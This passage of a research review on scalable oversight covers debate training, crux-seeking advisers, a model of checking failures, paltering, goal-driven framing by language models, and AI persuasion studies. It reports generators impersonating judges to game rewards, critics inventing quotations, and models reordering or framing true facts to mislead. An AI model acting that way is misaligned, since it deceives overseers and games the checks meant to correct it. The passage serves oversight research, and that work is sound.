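The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. Its effect after accuracy peaked was more important. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than a two-point gain suggests.

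These results depend on the word limit. In early trials without one, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think training by debate will probably end this way unless developers restrict the players. They also say that a word limit may leave a critic too little space to explain a subtle error clearly, but they do not measure how often this happened. The physics debaters, who were limited to 250 characters, had the same trouble.

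Limiting length does not remove rhetoric. With a limit of 150 words, the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. A program that checked quotations against the solution, like the one used in the story debates, would have caught the invented ones. Giving the generator a second turn helped this weak judge, although the generator used it partly to accuse the critic in capital letters.

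Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws did not keep it fair. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack.

Kenton and colleagues also tried something close to explicit argument by telling the generator, with no critic present, to write its solution in numbered steps of limited length. Accuracy peaked below that of the ordinary judge-only method and then fell rapidly, so the format did not protect a judge who had no critic to point out the bad step. They speculate that the format took up capacity the model needed for the mathematics, which would be another form of legibility tax. The judge may also have found a wrong solution more convincing when it came in tidy steps.

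In another test, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic to convince the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. Like the doctor in the *Gorgias*, the critic could fail to persuade even when it had the correct answer.

The judge in these experiments was not very weak, since it could solve about 67% of the problems by itself before any weakening. Kenton and colleagues report that a concurrent study by Wells and others found that the generator's accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in that study, which its model could mostly solve before training.

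### Advisers who may change their minds

A critic rewarded when the generator loses has a reason to invent disagreements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) removes that incentive. Two advisers who have reached different answers look for the crux, meaning the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. They discuss it for up to five turns, and after each turn either may adopt the other's answer. The advisers may write what they like, and the judge then reads the whole dialogue rather than only a stance or a short critique.

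The researchers used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two weaker models. In the table, "independent advice" means the judge read a separate case from each adviser, with no discussion between them.

| | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 52.2% | 46.3% |
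| Independent advice | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Search for the crux | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| Better adviser's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% |

Averaged over both pairs, the search for the crux gave 62.1% accuracy, compared with 49.2% for debate and 57.0% for independent advice. With the first pair, however, the judge did better when the advisers never spoke to each other. A judge who knew which adviser was better and always took its first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

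The method should give a weak judge one small point to check, but the judge did little checking. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, then accepted the shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all its mistakes were therefore false answers that both advisers had agreed on, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. When both advisers support a false answer, neither gives the judge a reason to doubt it. The advantage over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, which could benefit more from an argument between opponents.

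Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are generally honest, and they did not train the advisers on the results, so the study does not measure reward hacking. If a developer rewarded advisers whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, two copies of one model might learn to agree on whatever the judge finds easiest to believe.

### Two ways a human check can fail

A judge may accept a false claim because the check was too weak to expose it, or because the judge carried out a good check badly. Zhang and colleagues count these two failures separately in their September 2026 model of a person questioning an AI system.

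Let q be the highest chance that a check, carried out correctly, passes a false claim, however cleverly the system answers. Let c be the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. A false claim is caught for certain only when the person does the check properly and the check is one that exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). The chance that a false claim gets through one check is therefore at most

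1 − c(1 − q).

This is a worst case, in which every check that the person bungles passes the false claim.

With invented figures, suppose a test misses a false claim 20% of the time (q = 0.2) and the person carries it out correctly 90% of the time (c = 0.9). As before, a single failed check means rejection, and in this example the system always answers an honest question adequately. One check then lets through at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of false claims.

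| Checks passed | False claims accepted, if the person never errs | False claims accepted, with human error | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 20% | at most 28% | at least 90% |
| 2 | at most 4% | at most 7.8% | at least 81% |
| 3 | at most 0.8% | at most 2.2% | at least 73% |
| 5 | at most 0.03% | at most 0.2% | at least 59% |

With these figures, only exactly two checks guarantee that the overseer accepts at most 10% of false claims and at least 80% of true ones. In an example by Zhang and colleagues with the same targets and q, the person starts at 98.5% reliability and tires slightly with each check. Any number of checks from two to eleven then meets both targets.

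A single combined error rate would hide whether errors come from the test or from the person carrying it out. Someone who never makes mistakes, using a weaker test that misses 28% of false claims, would accept the same share of false claims as the checker in the table. But that person would also accept every true claim, while the checker in the table rejects some by mistake. The remedy for the checker's mistakes is a test that is easier to carry out, while the remedy for a weak test is a stronger one.

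The formula also shows that poor understanding can make an overseer accept more false claims as well as reject more true ones. Suppose a rule strips every example from the system's answers, and the person now carries out only 80% of the checks correctly. Two checks then let through up to 13% of false claims instead of 7.8%, and the guaranteed acceptance rate for true claims falls from 81% to 64%. No number of checks can now meet both targets. A restriction that makes each step harder to check therefore has to produce a stronger test to compensate.

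Zhang and colleagues let the person ask for clarification at any point. The answer can guide the next check, but it does not count as evidence for the claim. A vivid comparison could therefore help someone see what to check without helping to get the claim accepted. But these questions use up some of the limited number of rounds the person can manage.

Whether q is low depends on the task. In the running example, an AI system says that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as that Lee's keynote and Lee's panel must not overlap, and compares the times with the original records. If the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements, a random check misses the conflict 95% of the time. An organiser who carries out 98.5% of checks correctly would need 46 random checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 10%, and by then the guaranteed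 chance of accepting a good one would have dropped to about 50%. Checking each of the 20 requirements once would improve both figures. Random checks suit claims whose falsehood shows up in many places, and the obfuscated arguments from the physics debates are designed to prevent that.

Small checks can work better than a complete one if they are much easier to carry out. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who must decide whether a system has multiplied two matrices correctly. The person can redo the whole multiplication, or spend the same effort on five quick tests, each of which misses a wrong product at most half the time. They assume the person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time and each quick test correctly about 99% of the time.

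| | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five quick tests | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

If the checker may accept at most 5% of false claims and must accept at least 90% of true ones, only the quick tests qualify. But this result depends on guesses about how tiring each procedure is. If the full multiplication is half as tiring as the team first assumed, its figures become 3.4% and 96.6%, which meet both limits, and there is little reason to split the work.

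Nobody has yet measured c for people reviewing AI arguments in this way. Zhang and colleagues simulated the person with a second language model, and the answers it accepted were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and models but not for others. Zhang and colleagues also describe experiments from 2020 by Saunders and others, in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their opinions of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

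## What a speaker can still do with true and plain statements

Checking an argument step by step catches only false steps. A speaker can also mislead with statements that are all true, plain and easy to verify. In the ice-cube debate, the dishonest side divided the problem into true claims that led to the wrong answer. A rule against falsehood and ornament doesn't stop this, so the protection it gives depends on how much a speaker can mislead people with true, plain statements.

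### Paltering

This way of misleading people is called paltering, which *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) defines as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression. It differs from lying by commission, which is saying something false, and from lying by omission, which is keeping quiet about something relevant. For example, when an interviewer asked Bill Clinton in January 1998 whether he had had a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, he replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." This was true because the relationship had ended months earlier.

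Rogers and colleagues also describe a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating the candidate's pay, the recruiter tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten with the strongest credentials had interviews. Both statements are true, but the candidate will probably conclude that the recruiter could easily hire someone else. In the experiments, negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied outright. PsyPost reports that over half of the executives surveyed on a Harvard negotiation course admitted paltering in some or most of their negotiations. Francesca Gino is one of the paper's five authors, and Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* invites them to record who collected its data, as part of a wider review of work she co-wrote. The definition of paltering does not depend on those data.

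Explicit argument gives some protection against the recruiter. The recruiter never states the false step, that other suitable candidates exist, because the candidate supplies it herself. A recruiter who had to write out the conclusion and every step towards it would have to state the falsehood or abandon the argument. But this protection fails if the overseer doesn't notice that a step is missing.

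### Five true facts, opposite conclusions

Suppose a museum has tried opening on Mondays, and its trustees will continue only if this pays for itself. The accounts contain five relevant facts (all invented):

1. Monday tickets brought in £9,000.
2. Monday wages and heating cost £5,000.
3. Ticket sales on other days fell by £7,000, because some visitors switched to Mondays.
4. The café took £6,000 more than usual.
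5. The café spent £4,000 more than usual on food and staff.

| Facts the trustees hear | Apparent result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Profit of £4,000 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Loss of £3,000 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Profit of £3,000 |
| All five | Loss of £1,000 |

An adviser who favours Monday opening can stop after the second or fourth fact, and one who opposes it can stop after the third. Stopping after the third leads readers to the right verdict but makes the loss look three times as large as it was. Every sentence is plain and matches the accounts, so a rule against false statements, uncheckable claims and rhetorical devices would allow all four versions.

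The argument from the first two facts needs another premise, that Monday opening changed nothing else. This premise is false, and an overseer who insisted on seeing it could reject it. But to check it, the trustees would have to search the rest of the accounts for something that might not be there. A program that compares each statement with the accounts would not help, because no single entry confirms that nothing else changed. The judges in the story debates had the same problem, since no quotation could prove that the bounty hunters were absent.

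### What models do when they have a goal

A model that has all the facts may present them selectively without anyone telling it to mislead. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this on 160 invented decisions, 20 in each of eight fields including finance, healthcare and law. Each came with six facts in shuffled order, three in favour and three against.

The researchers tested twelve model configurations, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each model wrote two short summaries for the person making the decision. For the neutral summary, the researchers told it to use only the facts provided. For the other, they gave it a role and a goal, such as that of a health-plan enrolment specialist trying to get more families to enrol. The facts, their order and the request for a summary stayed the same. The researchers then measured how far each model's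 second summary departed from its neutral one.

| Measure | What counts as a shift | Average shift | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | More of the favourable facts included than of the adverse ones | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| Emphasis | More text about the favourable facts | 0.056 | 0.146 |
| Ordering | Favourable facts placed ahead of adverse ones | 0.106 | 0.171 |
| Specificity | Loss of numbers that were in the facts | 0.016 | 0.039 |
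| Framing | Wording that helps the goal | 0.202 | 0.305 |

The measures use different scales, so their sizes are not directly comparable. To measure ordering, the researchers scored each of the nine possible pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact as 1 if the favourable fact came first, 0 if the adverse fact did, and ½ if both first appeared in the same sentence. An average shift of 0.106 is equivalent to about one pair in nine changing order. To measure framing, a small AI model scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it helped the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. An average shift of 0.202 is equivalent to the wording of one fact in five changing from neutral to favourable. The framing shift was statistically significant for all twelve configurations, the ordering shift for eleven and the emphasis shift for seven.

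The models seldom left facts out. Adverse facts appeared 99.6% of the time in the neutral summaries and 98.5% in those written with a goal, although the share of summaries missing at least one fact of either kind rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. These results are weak evidence about selection in general, because six short facts fit easily into a summary. A system advising on a company merger might have thousands of facts to choose from and would have to omit most of them.

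One scenario shows what the framing score measures. A family is considering an insurance plan that could require it to pay up to $8,900 a year itself. The plan covers care outside its network only in listed emergencies. The enrolment specialist's summary says "just $8,900" and calls the limited cover an "emergency safety net". It also says that the network restriction keeps premiums low, which was not among the supplied facts. A rule against rhetorical devices would remove "just", and a check against the facts would catch the claim about premiums. The rule would also affect the neutral summary, which calls the limit "high" and the family's costs "unpredictable". The scores measure a change from the model's usual writing, which may already be unfair.

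Neither the rule nor the check would prevent the ordering shift. It remained significant for eleven configurations when Giannouris and colleagues considered only cases in which both summaries contained all six facts. Checking only whether each fact is present and accurate would reveal nothing wrong.

The researchers also asked two people to compare 50 pairs of summaries, the 25 with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without telling them which summary had a goal. These readers said the summary with a goal gave a more favourable impression than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs. The scores therefore reflect something readers notice. But these readers had all six facts, which an overseer may not have, and the researchers did not test whether the summaries led anyone to a worse decision.

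Larger models did not distort consistently less than smaller ones, and neither did models that reasoned before answering. The field mattered more, with distortion greatest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero in law for most models.

### Legal arguments: content, form and order

AI models can also have to judge one-sided but honest arguments. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided the judges who heard them. Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side, with instructions to be honest and faithful to the facts. Twenty configurations of AI judge then decided the cases, each time after reading one argument for each side, written by different advocates.

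The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so an advocate could win much more than half its cases only by arguing more persuasively. When the most and least persuasive advocates met, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. It might have won by making better legal points, or by making the same points more convincingly.

To separate content from form, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments that the real lawyers had made. If the judges' decisions depended on content, the summary should have helped weak advocates catch up with strong ones. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had the same model argue both sides of a case and gave only one side the summary. That side won more often in all eight pairings of an advocate and a judge, but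 its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%, and only the highest was statistically significant by itself.

Suttle and Lillis also expected content to matter more in American cases than in Irish ones, because models probably know more American law. The choice of advocate made more difference in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, but the difference between countries was significant in only 13. They conclude that legal content plays some part in persuasion, but they cannot say how much compared with rhetorical form. The small effects don't prove that form accounts for the rest, because a strong advocate may already have thought of everything in the lawyers' summary, so providing it would change nothing.

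Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments for the same side and agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Neither ranked GPT-4o last among the advocates, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges seem to have responded to something the graduates did not value, and a rule-maker can't ban it because nobody has identified what it is.

Suttle and Lillis then reran the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. This changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers measured consistency by having the judges decide the cases without arguments. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability c, two runs will disagree with probability 2c(1 − c). Applying this formula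 to each judge's average consistency gives the most disagreement that chance would produce if the arguments didn't change that consistency.

| Judge | Winner changed when the order was reversed | Usual answer without arguments | Most disagreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 11% | 92% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 93% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 18% | 97% | 6% |
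| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 26% | 94% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 88% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 72% | 40% |

Chance could therefore explain the whole result for Gemini, but it is unlikely to explain the results for Claude or Qwen. Running the same prompt twice with the arguments included would have been a better control, since judges may be less consistent when they have more to weigh. The cases were also unusually difficult, so a small influence could easily change the outcome.

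Of the 20 judges, three had a significant preference for whichever party came first and five for whichever came second, so no single correction would suit every judge.

### Why a ban on rhetoric leaves order effects

A speaker who states two facts has to put one of them first, however plainly they are stated. Likewise, one of two advocates has to address the judge first. A rule can require neutral wording, and an editor can delete "just" from "just $8,900" and leave the fact intact. A rule can also forbid a speaker to use order for effect, but it can't specify a neutral order.

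Order is also part of reasoning, because a reader needs the premises before a step that depends on them. But the six facts about the insurance plan do not depend on one another, so a speaker can arrange them in 720 ways without making the argument less valid. A rule-maker can remove this choice by fixing the order, drawing it at random or showing the overseer more than one version.

### An opponent who supplies what is missing

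Adding an opponent is the possible remedy with the most evidence. In the story debates run by Michael and colleagues, human judges were right more often when a second debater could add missing context than when they heard from only one consultant.

An opponent can correct a misleading omission only if they know the missing fact and have time to state it. If one museum adviser mentions only the Monday tickets and wages, the other can reply that sales fell on other days. The first can then bring up the café's takings, and the second can respond with the café's costs. The apparent result changes with every reply, so the trustees get the wrong answer if the debate ends after the third statement.

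An opponent may also protect a judge from one-sided pressure without helping it judge well. Suttle and Lillis had each judge reach a verdict without arguments, then gave it a single argument against that verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in 7% to 11% of trials, but GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did so in 82%. With two advocates, GPT-5-nano had appeared one of the hardest judges to sway. The researchers suggest that it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, and that its verdicts in two-sided cases were therefore closer to random.

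Asking more judges to look at the same evidence is a poor substitute for an opponent. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that AI models often accepted conclusions that truthful fragments did not establish. Checking for direct support helped, but majority votes and reviews of the same evidence did not solve the problem. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) use a theoretical model to show that a correct verdict does not determine what else the transcript conveys.

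### A duty to state contrary evidence

A rule could require speakers to disclose the strongest evidence against their own conclusions, rather than rely on an opponent to present it. Giannouris and colleagues tested a broader version of this duty on two small models. They kept the goal the same but told the models not to omit any of the facts, introduce framing bias, or soften or exaggerate any benefit or drawback.

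| | Goal only | Goal and duty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, framing shift | 0.185 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3 8B, ordering shift | 0.092 | −0.027 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, framing shift | 0.234 | 0.087 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordering shift | 0.085 | 0.043 |

The instruction removed most of the framing shift in both models. It halved the ordering shift in Llama and slightly reversed it in Qwen. These results are encouraging for such an easy measure, but neither model was rewarded for persuading the reader. Training may weaken compliance with such an instruction, just as the critic trained by Kenton and colleagues almost stopped confirming correct solutions.

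Disclosing only the strongest contrary fact may not be enough either. An adviser who favours Monday opening could disclose that fact, the £7,000 fall in ticket sales on other days, and still report a profit of £3,000 by counting the café's takings but not its costs. The duty would have to cover every fact that could change the conclusion, and an overseer who doesn't know those facts can't tell whether the adviser has complied. An opponent could help to enforce the duty, for example under a rule that a speaker loses if the opponent produces stronger contrary evidence than the speaker disclosed. None of these studies tried such a rule.

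### Random or reversed order

Shuffling an answer works only if it happens after the system has written it. JANUS shuffled the facts before giving them to the models, and the models with a goal still tended to move the favourable ones forward. Shuffling also suits only the parts of an answer that don't depend on one another, such as separate facts or the turns of two advocates, because something like a shuffled proof would be very hard to follow.

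Randomizing the order of arguments prevents either side from gaining an advantage over many cases by always having the better position. In training, it would prevent a debater from earning more reward on average just by speaking first. But it does not make any particular verdict more reliable, and a side can still lose because of where its argument came in the order.

Running each case in both orders helps more, because it shows the overseer which verdicts depend on the order. An AI judge can do this easily, but a person can't forget the first version before reading the second, so human oversight would need different people for each order. The legal experiment is good evidence that reversing the order exposes unstable verdicts, but it doesn't show that stable verdicts are more often correct, because the appeals had no agreed right answer. Accepting only the stable verdicts would have left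 11% to 58% of the trials undecided, depending on the judge.

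## AI conversations about conspiracy beliefs, with and without persuasion

Dow found it plausible that plain speech tends to lose. The best evidence that plain speech can get people to accept an unwelcome truth comes from conversations in which AI models discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) set out to explain a result they had published in *Science* in 2024. Talking with an AI model had substantially weakened people's belief in a conspiracy theory, and the effect was still there two months later. This was surprising because corrections usually have only modest effects on such beliefs. Many psychologists attribute the beliefs to group loyalty or distrust of officials, which evidence alone would not remove. But the result did not show why the conversations worked. Besides supplying evidence, the model had been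 friendly and fluent and had written at length, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. In the new experiments, they removed such features one at a time.

### Eight versions of one conversation

The researchers recruited American adults online and asked them to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and what had led them to it. A language model condensed each answer into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI model, and rated the sentence again. The analysis covers only people who named a conspiracy theory and first rated their confidence at 50 or above. Common choices were a plot to kill President Kennedy, a cover-up of contact with aliens, and American government involvement in the attacks of 11 September 2001.

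The first experiment used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, whose average starting confidence was 81.8.

| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatment | Nothing: the model tries to persuade, using reasons and evidence | 333 | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The model informs and does not try to persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model keeps its replies as short as possible | 137 | 13.8 |
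| Overt | Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expect a debate with the model | 131 | 11.9 |
| General statement | The rated sentence omits the participant's own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Participants give the first rating before describing their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| No facts | The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

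For the informing version, the researchers told the model to give accurate information about the state of the evidence, explain why the main claims were true or false, and respond in detail to whatever the participant had said. For the version without facts, they kept the instruction to persuade but barred the model from using counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other kind of reasoning. The model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

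The informing model lowered belief by 11.6 points, with no detectable loss from giving up persuasion. However, with groups of this size, the experiment could reliably detect only losses of at least six or seven points or so, which is more than half the full effect. After adjustment for people's starting beliefs, the plausible range for the informing model runs from 3.7 points worse than the full treatment to 4.9 points better. Giving up persuasion may therefore have removed as much as a third of the effect, but almost certainly not half.

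The model that had to persuade without facts did 7.2 points worse than the model in the full treatment, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 11.4. Even its small effect may partly reflect beliefs changing on their own, because the first experiment had no group that did not discuss the conspiracy belief.

In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, 203 of the 903 participants chatted with the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among the 336 people who had the full conversation. Another 364 read a single message that answered the reasons they had given, with no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. People can apparently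 take in much of an unwelcome argument without questioning the speaker, at least if the speaker already knows why they hold their belief.

These averages can make the conversations sound more decisive than they were. An overseer usually has to accept or reject a claim, and a person who goes from 81 to 70 still believes the theory. Most people who began above the midpoint of the scale stayed there after hearing the case against their theory. In the first experiment, 16.5% of them ended below the midpoint after the full treatment, and 17.5% after talking with the informing model. In the second, the figures were 23.1% for the full conversation, 16.8% for the single message and 1.5% for the unrelated chat.

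### What the informing model still did

Costello and colleagues had another model rate the first message of each conversation in the first experiment. The informing model relied on evidence about as much as the persuading one and used stories, analogies and examples at least as much, but it did much less to build rapport or find common ground. In the terms used earlier, it cut back on a rhetorical device and kept its aids to understanding. The researchers had also told it to use simple language.

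When barred from using facts, the model used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. This evidently did little to change people's minds. But the ban removed evidence, sources and reasoning together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

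Other analyses suggest that reasoning mattered. Belief fell further in conversations where more of the model's claims were inferences, for example that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep a secret for fifty years. A larger share of specific facts made no clear difference. These findings are correlations, and the model adapted each conversation to the person, so they are weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned versions.

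The informing model did not have to list its premises or separate its steps. The experiment therefore tested the removal of a persuasive aim, and explicit argument in the strict sense remains untested on conspiracy beliefs. The model also wrote fluently and chose its evidence to fit what each person had said. Such tailoring helps people see why a fact is relevant, but a system arguing for a false conclusion could use what a person has told it to avoid the objections that person could raise.

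The evidence was also easy to understand. One reply explained that the flag on the moon had a horizontal rod along its top edge to hold it out. Anyone who thought the flag was waving in a wind can see at once why this matters. The evidence in the physics debates was much harder for judges to understand. The conspiracy experiments therefore show that plain argument can overcome people's unwillingness to believe something, which is a different problem from being unable to understand the argument.

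Participants could also understand the point about the rod without knowing whether there was a rod. The chat had no equivalent of the verified quotations in the story debates, so participants who didn't look things up had to take the model's word. In combined data from the researchers' second experiment and the two from 2024, the treatment lowered belief by about 17 points among people with fairly high trust in AI and about 11 among those with fairly low trust. The effect among the less trusting suggests that people were not simply deferring to the AI, but they were not verifying its facts either.

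### Was the model always right?

The remaining limitation is that the model was nearly always arguing for the truth, or at least against something doubtful. The researchers had a web-searching model assess the theories, and it classed just over 70% as false or mostly false, about a quarter as mixed or plausible, and the rest as too vague to check. In the full treatment, the persuading model had instructions to talk people out of their theory whatever it was, so it sometimes argued against a belief with some merit.

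In the first experiment, belief in clearly false theories fell by an average of 13.4 points with the persuading model and 15.3 with the informing one. If every version had the same mix of theories, the published averages imply that belief in the other theories fell by only about 5 and 3 points. One would hope for such a gap from a method that tracks the truth, and it was larger with the informing model, but the 3-point figure is based on fewer than forty people. In the second experiment, a similar calculation for the full conversation gives falls of about 14 points for clearly false theories and 11 for the rest, so GPT-5.2, which was trying to persuade, seems to have moved people almost as far when the theory was not clearly false.

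The results also varied by theory. Belief fell by about 21 points among people who thought the moon landings were a hoax, but did not fall among the 17 whose theory concerned MKUltra, a real CIA programme of mind-control experiments. Seventeen people are too few to settle anything, and some of their beliefs went beyond what is on record, but the contrast is at least consistent with the conversations weakening false beliefs more than true ones.

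A proper test would give the same instructions to a model arguing for a false conclusion and measure how many people it convinced. *Just the Facts* has no such condition. Costello and others report in a separate 2026 preprint that language models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so whether a model strengthens or weakens these beliefs depends at least partly on what it argues for.

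### More claims, more persuasion

Political persuasion experiments provide better evidence about what happens when the facts are unreliable. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The models followed one of eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values were less effective than that basic instruction.

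The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Plain argument again did well compared with storytelling and emotional appeals.

But the models' claims were often inaccurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals on a sample. The share was lower for some of the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

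Some of the other changes that the researchers tried are in the table. All figures are in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending whichever draft reply a second model predicted would persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
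| Telling a model to use invented information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The second row shows a mild version of the danger in training on human approval. The researchers rewarded predicted persuasion, not falsehood, by selecting among at least a dozen drafts, and accuracy fell a little as a side effect. In the last row, deliberately making things up did not make the model more persuasive. Falsehood seems to have been a by-product of making more claims, perhaps because the model ran out of good ones, rather than the reason it persuaded people.

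These findings are in some tension with the conspiracy experiments. In the concise version, GPT-4 made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26 and persuaded people at least as well. At 0.3 points per claim, the shorter replies should have reduced persuasion by roughly 2.5 points, but the plausible range for that comparison excludes a reduction that large. The subject may explain the difference. A person who doubts the moon landing because of the flag may need one particular fact, while a question about taxes or immigration has many considerations on each side and rarely a decisive one.

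### Against debaters and canvassers

The next experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Debaters chose the issues, had paid time to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information. Members of the public chatted by text with a human or an AI persuader, without being told which.

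The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after about eight hours of practice with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They still trailed the AI models by 4.1 points.

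The models' advantage seems to have come from how much they said. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models used fewer intensifying words than the humans did, so emphatic language does not explain the lead, and deleting every loaded adjective would have left most of it intact.

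Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little support, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument the listener cares about, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, quantity is a rhetorical device even when every sentence is a plain statement of fact. The data do not show which explanation is right. A rule against ornament would not address any of these effects. A word limit would, but it would also hinder honest speakers, as it did in the physics debates.

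The most worrying result for oversight is that listeners could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and equally associated with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

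So factual argument persuades, but a claim argued in a factual style can still be false. An overseer who listens only to systems that give reasons and evidence, but cannot check the evidence, will tend to believe whichever system supplies the most of it. In Alexander's terms, a stream of unchecked facts is a symmetric weapon. Selectively chosen facts can mislead even when each one is accurate, but here many were inaccurate and people still failed to notice.

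The political experiments used issues with no agreed right answer, so the researchers could measure whether individual claims were true but not whether people reached true conclusions. A persuader can move someone to a sensible view with a few wrong statistics. Unlike the story debates, these experiments also had no opponent or quotation checker, so the finding about inaccurate claims applies more to consultancy than to debate.

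### Whether listeners get better at judging

A judge who hears many accurate explanations might in time learn to recognise inaccurate ones. Informative AI systems would then have the added value of training their own overseers.

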